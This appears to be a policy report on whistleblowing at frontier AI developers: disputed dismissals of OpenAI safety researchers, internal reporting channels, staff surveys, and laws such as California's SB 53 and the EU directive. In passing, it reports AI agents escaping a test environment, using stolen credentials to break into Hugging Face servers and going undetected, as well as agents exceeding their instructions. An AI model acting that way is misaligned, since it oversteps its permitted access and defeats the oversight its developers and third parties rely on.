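The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed a vice president in charge of product policy. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and doubted that the company could keep sexual content away from children. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called absolutely false. The company said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. As an executive, she had direct access to the people making the decision, so the case provides little evidence of how well concerns from rank-and-file staff reach them.

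In both cases, OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to the concern, and outsiders could not check it. The timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation. Safety and policy staff raise concerns as part of their job, so almost any dismissal from those teams, fair or unfair, will come after the employee has raised one.

### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The most contested case began with the incident that led Anthropic to search its own records. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI failed to detect the incident for several days, according to a letter to Altman published by Representative Casar's office. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate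 independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The newspaper's sources said OpenAI had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (relayed in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

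OpenAI said that day that an investigation had confirmed the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and it described a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October it called the matter a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI argued that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not publish the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

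**The researchers' account.** On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Between the letter and their posts on social media, each described a different accusation:

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
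|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni | The same investigation, and talks between companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He worked with board members and executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details |
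| Wang | Co-leader of the program on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe | Access to an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |

They also denied leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article on 1 September about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was hard to monitor. They wrote that the article had undermined their own attempt to get several companies to limit such designs. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised it with them, so they had no chance to answer. Korbak said the company gave him its reason only orally, before a guard took his badge and walked him out.

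According to further reports in October, OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Constantin (2026) adds that the researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside. The setting could have hidden a breach or been an ordinary privacy precaution. It also means neither side can produce the messages to settle the question.

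The two accounts could both be true. OpenAI could have had a clear written rule while managers tolerated or even encouraged looser practice during an unprecedented investigation. Someone could then break the rule while doing what their superiors seemed to want. Judging the case fairly would require the policies as they stood at the time, the material the three shared, any executive approval, and information on how the company treated other employees who did the same. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel records or security details, but it could show them to an independent reviewer.

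Critics saw the dismissals as a sign that OpenAI did not mean its promises of outside scrutiny. On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the access that employees have. Koch (2026) and two other supporters of whistleblowers argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing it. This assumes that the sharing was authorised, which the two sides dispute. OpenAI has denied giving up its commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

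On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also sent 11 sets of questions about what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November, though a letter of this kind does not legally require a reply.

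The dismissals' effect on colleagues does not depend on who is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month can now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. They have their own motives for stressing this, but the effect is plausible, since many of Milliken's interviewees had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. If Wang's account is complete, her case would be especially discouraging, because aviation's reporting system protects people who promptly report an honest mistake. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which it could do without conceding anything about the dismissals.

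### Two employees' warning before the break-in

The Hugging Face incident is also the clearest AI case so far of management not heeding a specific warning. According to Casar's October letter, the two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives about weak security did so months before the break-in and warned specifically that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Constantin says OpenAI did not mention this warning when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

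By the end of October, OpenAI said it had run its new monitors on a replay of the incident and they had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. This supports the employees' view that better monitoring was possible and would have mattered, but does not prove it. OpenAI built the monitors after learning what the break-in looked like, and nobody has published how many false alarms they would have raised in the preceding months. Still, the employees had warned of a particular weakness that executives could have checked at the time.

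### Public resignations

Other insiders have made broader claims when they resigned. In September 2026, a researcher named Coxon left Anthropic after spending three years there and at OpenAI on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote in a resignation letter posted on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026). The letter drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with opposing views on AI to support the same bill, according to *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026).

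David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and worked on safety, published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October in which he called the company's culture "broken". He wrote that safety controls fail repeatedly across the industry and that AI developers should adopt standards as strict as those for nuclear power plants. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, according to iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

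Coxon probably had more political influence in a week than any internal report ever has, but a triage desk could have done little with his letter. Most of it was a judgment about the whole industry that other informed people dispute, and it identified no test to repeat or log to read. Robinson's claim about repeated failures would be easier to check if someone listed the failures. Both cases show that some insiders want a change of direction rather than the repair of a fault, and a reporting channel cannot give them that change.

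### Reports that changed a decision

OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements is the best-documented reversal among these cases, but it took a public refusal and press coverage. Google's cancellation of its Chinese search engine also followed public protest, and neither reversal resulted from an internal channel.

A stronger candidate for an internal success is OpenAI's decision, around the start of October 2026, to delay its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the high standard required. Someone inside must have produced the evidence for that decision, so staff knowledge may have reached an executive in time. But the decision came shortly after several public incidents in which OpenAI's agents exceeded their instructions, and the public does not know whether a rank-and-file report, a routine test or outside pressure led to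 the delay.

Staff can also act together to try to influence decisions. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", signed by 394 OpenAI employees. A petition makes it harder to single anyone out and shows managers that a view is widely held, which an information escrow is also meant to do. However, a petition works only for opinions that people can state openly, so it would not work for a confidential result known to four engineers.

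### Why public cases over-represent failures

A safety concern that a manager resolves in a week seldom becomes public. Suppose staff make 1,000 reports, and the company handles 800 well and 200 badly. If 0.5% of the well-handled reports and 10% of the badly handled ones become public, the public will hear of 4 successes and 20 failures. Five in six public cases will be failures, even though the company handled four in five reports well.

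The public record also over-represents certain people. Those who have left can speak more freely than those who still have shares to lose, and people with savings or a reputation are better able to withstand a fight. Annotation workers appear in the record as an anonymous group of more than 30, while well-known researchers appear by name. OpenAI accounts for six of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, but these counts don't show which companies handle concerns worst. Journalists may have more sources at those two, and a company where everybody is too frightened to talk would have no cases.

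Companies add a bias in the opposite direction when they choose which incidents to describe. Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that outsiders currently hear about a lab's safety incidents only if the lab chooses to disclose them. A developer can publish an account of a fault that its staff caught and omit one that they reported without result.

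## The internal channels AI developers now run

According to AIWI's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), OpenAI was the only frontier company that had published its policy when the campaign began in July 2025. Anthropic published part of its policy that December. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have released only fragments, such as codes of conduct, but they have answered questions from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Outsiders can therefore compare how the companies promise to handle reports, but not how well they keep those promises.

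### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the December 2025 version, reports went to Jared Kaplan, the executive who was then in charge of carrying out that policy as Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about Kaplan went to the company's president. Staff could report anonymously through a platform supplied by NAVEX, a hotline company, and outside research partners could apparently use it too, according to AIWI. Staff can open the platform on a personal device to avoid leaving a trace on Anthropic's systems.

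This arrangement had a conflict of interest because, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the same officer approves decisions to develop or release models. An engineer who thought a release had broken the framework might have had to report it to the person who approved it.

In February 2026 Anthropic added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Version 3.4 of the framework, from July 2026, now gives staff a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The informal route could be especially useful to people who think they need solid data before they speak, a belief Detert and Edmondson found among employees elsewhere.

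Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, correct any problems it substantiates and document its findings. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. However, the framework does not name the investigators, set a deadline for answering the reporter or offer an appeal.

The larger gap is in what staff can report. Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, so an engineer who thinks they judged badly may have no breach to report. A channel for reporting breaches covers less when the framework relies more on judgment. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic because version 3.0 of the framework retreated from its commitments to pause development. Bullock and Arnold had warned that protections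 tied to company policy have this problem.

Anthropic also runs an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. It describes only the channel for breaches of the framework as anonymous. A separate, unpublished policy covers violations of law, company policies and Anthropic's standards. Anthropic told the institute that its whistleblowing policy covers credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken, but outsiders cannot check how the company would handle such a concern.

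### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) gave staff four main ways to raise concerns: a manager, human resources, the legal team and an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. Transformer objected that the channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The replacement, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), puts a compliance team in charge of the hotline. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and the compliance team can exchange messages with the reporter through the hotline.

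The new policy runs to 13 pages, compared with three for the old one. In AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the nonprofit judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. It welcomed the new deadlines for replying to reporters, but those deadlines appear only in the procedure for misconduct. OpenAI handles AI safety concerns differently:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
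|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fraud, harassment, intentional breach of an AI safety policy | Unsafe model behaviour, weak safeguards, gaps in testing |
| Question for the reviewer | Did somebody break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, such as compliance, employee relations or security | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
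| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days, as a target | No deadline |
| News for the reporter | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | When the review ends |
| Formal investigation | Yes, for credible allegations | No |

The safety procedure would help more if a warning had never reached the decision-makers than if they had heard it and misjudged it. For example, a reviewer asking whether the right people had enough information could well have approved the launch of OpenAI's sycophantic update, because the company already knew of its testers' doubts. The compliance team can take a concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, but the policy gives the reporter no right to insist on this or to appeal.

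Staff may also be unsure which procedure applies. An intentional breach of OpenAI's AI safety policies is misconduct, but noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework, is listed as a safety concern. An engineer who discovers that a team skipped a required test often won't know whether it did so on purpose. If the compliance team assumes it was an honest oversight, the report won't receive the deadlines or formal investigation that apply to misconduct.

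OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes a pattern of isolating someone who raised a concern, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some exception is necessary because a single report could otherwise shield an employee from all later criticism. But the exception also gives a resentful manager an excuse for retaliation, and dissenting staff at the US nuclear regulator commonly complained of poor reviews.

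The policy covers contractors, but it instructs them to report misconduct to their own employer first unless OpenAI employees are involved or the matter is an emergency. A data labeller at an outside firm might therefore have to report first to a supervisor who wants to keep OpenAI's business.

OpenAI's policy lets all staff report to regulators, law enforcement agencies and Congress without telling the company. It does not give them the same freedom to talk to independent safety organisations, and OpenAI (2026) reiterates that staff still may not reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. Staff who work with outside evaluators therefore depend on the company's permission, and the extent of that permission is disputed in the case of the three safety researchers it dismissed.

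### Five companies' answers compared

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked AI developers 16 questions about whistleblowing in 2025 and again in 2026. In the table below, the answers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are from 2026. The answers from Google and xAI are from 2025, because in 2026 Google reported no changes and xAI did not respond. The 2025 scores come from FLI's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

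| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | Policy on framework breaches | Full policy | Code of conduct | Code of conduct, harassment policy | None |
| Covers safety concerns that break no specific rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Covers misleading claims about AI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protects former staff | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes | No answer |
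| Protects contractors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No answer |
| AI expertise for investigations | Own experts; can consult other staff | Can consult staff experts | Own experts, staff experts and a budget for outside ones | Can consult staff experts | No answer |
| Deadlines | No answer | Acknowledge in 7 days, update in 30 | The same, plus outcome in 90 days | No answer | None |
| Contract clauses that could deter safety disclosures | None | Limit public disclosure only | Limit public disclosure only | No answer | No answer |
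| Policy score out of 10, 2025 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Policy score out of 10, 2026 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

All five companies chose the most favourable answer on independence, claiming that the staff who handle whistleblowing reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Their answers therefore don't distinguish xAI, which listed managers, lawyers, human resources and government authorities as recipients of reports, from companies that also let staff report to a board member.

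xAI's policy has the narrowest scope, covering only violations of the law. A researcher who believed that a lawful release was dangerous would have no basis for a report under it. The company explained its decision not to publish the policy by saying that it applies only to xAI employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). That is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy is also for the people who work for it.

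Google gave the strongest answer on deadlines. It promised an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, and said that whistleblowers may go to senior leaders or regulators if it misses these deadlines. Yet in both years the institute gave Google 0 out of 10 for prompt acknowledgement and 2 for timely feedback. The institute may have discounted Google's answer because the company's public documents do not confirm it. Google also acknowledged that some of its channels are closed to former staff and contractors, which matters for people who wait until they have left to speak.

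Meta accounts for most of the improvement between the two years, partly because it answered the questionnaire for the first time. It is developing a procedure for reports about catastrophic risks and breaches of its safety framework. Every such report will eventually reach an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. These people should understand a technical warning, but some of them may have made the decision the employee is questioning.

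Meta's conduct in another case may affect staff more than its written promises. The company obtained an arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, from promoting her critical memoir or disparaging the company. Each breach carries a $50,000 penalty. Her book is not a report about AI safety, but a Meta researcher thinking of speaking publicly would probably consider the penalty.

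The scores are too rough to rank the top three companies. Google's score rose by 0.7, more than twice the gap between any two of the three in 2026, although Google reported no changes. The institute also gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, down from 10 the year before, although OpenAI's policy explicitly describes it. Restoring those 10 points would raise OpenAI's overall score from 5.4 to about 5.6. But OpenAI also received full marks for a separate route for complaints about senior executives, whereas AIWI found no commitment to one in the policy.

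Some of the answers also describe broader protections than the policies behind them provide. In reply to a question that mentioned journalists and civil society groups, OpenAI said it fully protects disclosures to outsiders when internal channels fail, but it added a note that referred only to government agencies.

### Publishing a policy and publishing results

A good policy can coexist with a hotline that nobody trusts. AIWI therefore separates three levels of openness in AIWI's *AI Companies*, its call for publication:

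- **Level 0:** the company discloses that a policy exists and perhaps gives a contact address.
- **Level 1:** it publishes the policy in enough detail for outsiders to judge its scope, procedures and protections.
- **Level 2:** it publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were.

OpenAI has reached Level 1, and so has Anthropic for breaches of its framework. AIWI found no major AI company at Level 2. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies in its 2026 index a zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work. No developer that either group reviewed regularly publishes how many concerns staff raised, what investigators found and how long staff waited for an answer.

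Companies in other industries do publish such figures. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic could probably do the same with little extra work, because it already has to document its reports and update its board on them every quarter. AIWI says Anthropic once informally told METR, the nonprofit evaluator, about how much Anthropic's staff used the company's channel.

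Even a small number of reports could be informative. Suppose 12 people raise safety concerns in a year, at a company where 10% of staff normally leave each year. If departures had nothing to do with reporting, the chance that four or more of the 12 would leave is

1 − (0.282 + 0.377 + 0.230 + 0.085) = 0.026

where the four numbers in brackets are the chances that exactly zero, one, two or three would leave. Four departures would therefore be a reason to look for retaliation, though not proof, since people who are already unhappy may be more likely both to report and to resign. A count of reports alone would reveal much less, for the reasons that apply to any hotline.

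### Asking staff directly

A hotline works only if staff know about it and are willing to use it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers and found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One survey respondent wrote of their company's procedures that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI does not give the number of interviewees, so these accounts identify barriers but do not measure how common they are.

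A company can avoid some of these barriers by asking staff for their views instead of waiting for them to raise concerns. Anthropic promises to do this for its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models every three to six months. Under its framework, the company asks staff to comment on weaknesses in each draft and passes the comments to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. After those two approve the report, the comments also go to the board and to an independent trust that helps choose board members. At least 200 employees see the final, unredacted report.

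This should make it easier to notice a false or incomplete claim about safety, but the choice of readers matters. If a company with 4,000 employees picked 200 readers at random, each employee would have a 5% chance of seeing the report. If four engineers knew of a particular fault, the chance of reaching at least one of them would be about 19% (1 − 0.95^4). Sending each section to the people who did the work it describes would be far more effective.

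Anthropic has also polled staff about what its models can do. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.5, the safety document it published with the model in November 2025, it surveyed 18 of its heaviest internal users of Claude. None thought the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher or engineer at the company, an ability that would have called for stricter safeguards. A unanimous answer from so few people is weak evidence. If 15% of similar staff disagreed, a random sample of 18 would still miss all of them about one time in 20 (0.85^18 ≈ 5%).

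The next poll's result was less clear. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Two thought it already could, three thought it likely with three months of improvements to the tools around the model, and eleven thought it unlikely even with those improvements. Several of the five who thought it possible or likely had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this view, so Anthropic contacted them. It concluded that all five had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as 0 out of 16.

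The five may well have misunderstood the question, but some of the 11 whose answers supported the company's conclusion could have too, and the system card mentions no similar check on them. Correcting mistakes in only one direction biases the result even if every correction is right. The follow-up also shows that Anthropic could tell who had given which answer. An employee who expects a call after giving an inconvenient answer may choose a safer one next time.

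Outside evaluators can ask instead, but they often hear only from people the company chooses. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it relied partly on the company's answers to a checklist of assurances. A company gives agreed answers to such a checklist, and an engineer who disagrees may never speak to the evaluator. Anthropic expects to answer follow-up questions from the external reviewers of its Risk Reports, but its framework does not guarantee them private interviews with staff.

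The Future of Life Institute's standard for a healthy reporting culture includes an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company of 3,000 people could meet that threshold even if 900 did not agree, and all 900 could work in the same department. Interviews at the Saint Lucie nuclear plant revealed this kind of concentrated fear. An evaluator could likewise interview the teams that test a developer's models, provided it chose the interviewees itself and kept what each person said from their managers.

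## Laws and outside bodies that receive reports

A company can change its own reporting policy but not the laws that protect people who report. These laws differ most in whether they cover reports of dangers that break no rule, and few require the recipient to do anything with a report.

| Law | Who is protected | For reporting what | To whom | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of any law or regulation | Government, a superior, or a colleague able to correct the problem | The attorney general refers hotline calls to the right authority |
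| California SB 53 | Employees whose work concerns serious AI incidents | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or certain colleagues | Large developers update the reporter monthly and directors quarterly; the attorney general publishes yearly summaries |
| New York's general law | Current and former employees, and many contractors | Violations; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | A superior or public body, usually after telling the employer | No set duty |
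| Illinois's general law | Employees | Violations; substantial and specific dangers to employees or the public | A superior or public body | No set duty |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The company, a national authority or an EU body; the public as a last resort | Acknowledge within 7 days and report back within 3 months, or 6 for an authority in justified cases |
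| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a US bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law; failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Federal agencies, Congress, or a superior | No set duty |

### California's general law and its gap

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Labor Code § 1102.5*, employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that their information reveals a violation, so they are still protected if they make an honest mistake.

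Section 1102.5 does not cover conduct that is dangerous but lawful. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a model despite tests showing that it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the release breaks no law, the section does not protect a tester who warns the government. Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clear public policy, but employees can rarely predict how a judge will apply that principle.

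### Who can report under SB 53

California partly filled the gap with SB 53, which its governor signed in September 2025. It applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and imposes further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring.

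This definition, read literally, leaves out most rank-and-file staff, including many of the engineers who train models or build products with them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers the definition unclear. It could include anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent theft of the weights, or only the safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks.

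Other employees still have their rights under section 1102.5, and SB 53 gives them more violations to report. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A product engineer who learns that the company skipped a test its framework required has legal protection for reporting this to the attorney general. If the company ran every required test and the engineer still thinks the release is dangerous, the engineer would have protection for saying so only as a covered employee.

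Even covered employees can report a lawful danger only if it amounts to a catastrophic risk. They must have reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
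- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some severe hazards. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a company releases a model that it knows will carry out devastating cyberattacks with a little coaxing. The Institute for Law & AI thinks SB 53 does not cover attacks that a human directs, however large. A safety researcher who reported such a model might have no protection, unless the company had also broken a rule, for example by lying about a risk that does meet the definition.

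Neither California law covers contractors, although a court might treat someone who works full-time for one developer as an employee. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but late amendments removed the contractors, according to a legislative analysis (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025). Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that the late changes also weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Outside workers who label data or try to provoke harmful answers from a model have the weakest protection, though they may be the first to see a danger.

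### What happens to a report under SB 53

The law requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. Developers must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and any action taken. Under its published procedure for safety concerns, OpenAI promises an update only when the review ends. Developers must also share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report.

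Anyone in the covered group can use the anonymous process to report in good faith, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who is identified after reporting an honest hunch might therefore have no claim. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the law does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify the reporter, and that this is easier when few staff are eligible to report.

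If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. That would help in cases like the disputed dismissals at OpenAI, where outsiders could not check the company's reasons. But a disclosure to METR would not have qualified, because SB 53's list of recipients does not include independent evaluators.

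A court can also order a company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and it must consider how the retaliation might frighten colleagues. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Other violations of SB 53 can cost a large developer $1 million each.

Under SB 53, the attorney general has fewer duties towards people who make reports than the companies do. The law sets no deadline for the office to answer them and does not require it to investigate. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary every year, covering only the reports that the office has reviewed.

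### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which regulate frontier developers, take effect at the start of 2027. Employees who report breaches can rely on their state's general whistleblower law, which in both states also covers dangers that break no law. Bullock and Arnold quote the Illinois standard, under which an employee needs a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The standard sets no minimum number of deaths, so a researcher in Chicago who feared that a model would seriously injure ten people could have protection that a colleague in San Francisco lacked.

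### Bills in Congress

No federal law specifically protects AI workers. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed one, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month the two senators also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

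The bill would cover contractors and would not require a catastrophe. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, interest and compensation. The Institute for Law & AI views the bill favourably, mainly because it covers dangers to public safety.

One phrase in the bill could undo much of that advantage. Where no law has been broken, the bill protects a report about "a failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than a report about the danger itself. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out that the employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company could add a weak safeguard and argue that it had responded appropriately. The phrase gives companies a chance to fix a problem first, but an employee who reports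 before the response has clearly failed could be unprotected.

Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover outside evaluators. An evaluator who finds that a developer has reported test results selectively may work for a nonprofit that has no paid contract with the developer, and so would be neither its employee nor its contractor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had a similar gap. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress later amended the law to include subsidiaries.

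The gap for evaluators will matter more as developers use more of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Gitau and colleagues' other proposals deal with pressures that are common at AI companies. They would:

- count lost equity as a loss that the company must make good
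- forbid retaliation through a worker's visa or immigration status
- presume that punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise
- fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation.

A company with revenue of $5 billion would face a maximum fine of $50 million. The proposals come from two advocacy groups, AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, so they represent the reporters' side. A 90-day presumption, for instance, could encourage someone who expects to be dismissed to file a report first.

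Whistleblower protection has been less secure in the broader AI bills. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, had a section on it, but the July FRONTIER Act dropped that section, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. By 4 December, the three main proposals were a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, none of which was law. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and government oversight but does not mention whistleblowers.

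### Agreements that discourage reporting

Protection against dismissal does little for people who believe they have signed away the right to report. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding a person's contact with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act against a company over the wording of an agreement even if the company has never sued anyone to enforce it.

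In 2024, lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers argued in a letter to the SEC that the company's agreements broke the rule by not exempting reports to the agency. OpenAI had already promised to change its exit agreements. Even a successful complaint would have had a limited effect, because the rule covers only communication with the SEC about securities law. An engineer with a safety concern could rely on it only if the company had misled investors about the danger.

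The federal AI bill would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against someone who had made a protected report. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to follow Rule 21F-17 and also forbid companies from using such agreements to discourage reporting. An unenforceable agreement could still deter an employee who assumes it is valid and never calls a lawyer. SB 53 already forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. An earlier draft mentioned only rules, regulations and policies, and the Institute for Law & AI thought this wording would probably miss agreements with individuals.

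### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel. People may instead report directly to an authority, and the directive also protects colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation over a report. People may go public if an authority has failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill explicitly protects disclosure to the public.

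The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who report unlawful conduct, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, but it does not generally protect those who report lawful dangers. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Releasing a model with a known, serious hazard may therefore break the law in the EU even if it would be lawful in the United States.

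The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions and updates through an encrypted inbox. For the first eight months, someone who reported only a breach of the AI Act was not guaranteed the Directive's protection. The Directive's deadlines bind companies and national authorities but not EU bodies, so people who use the tool may not get an answer within three months.

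A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool too, but would probably have to rely on American law if the company retaliated.

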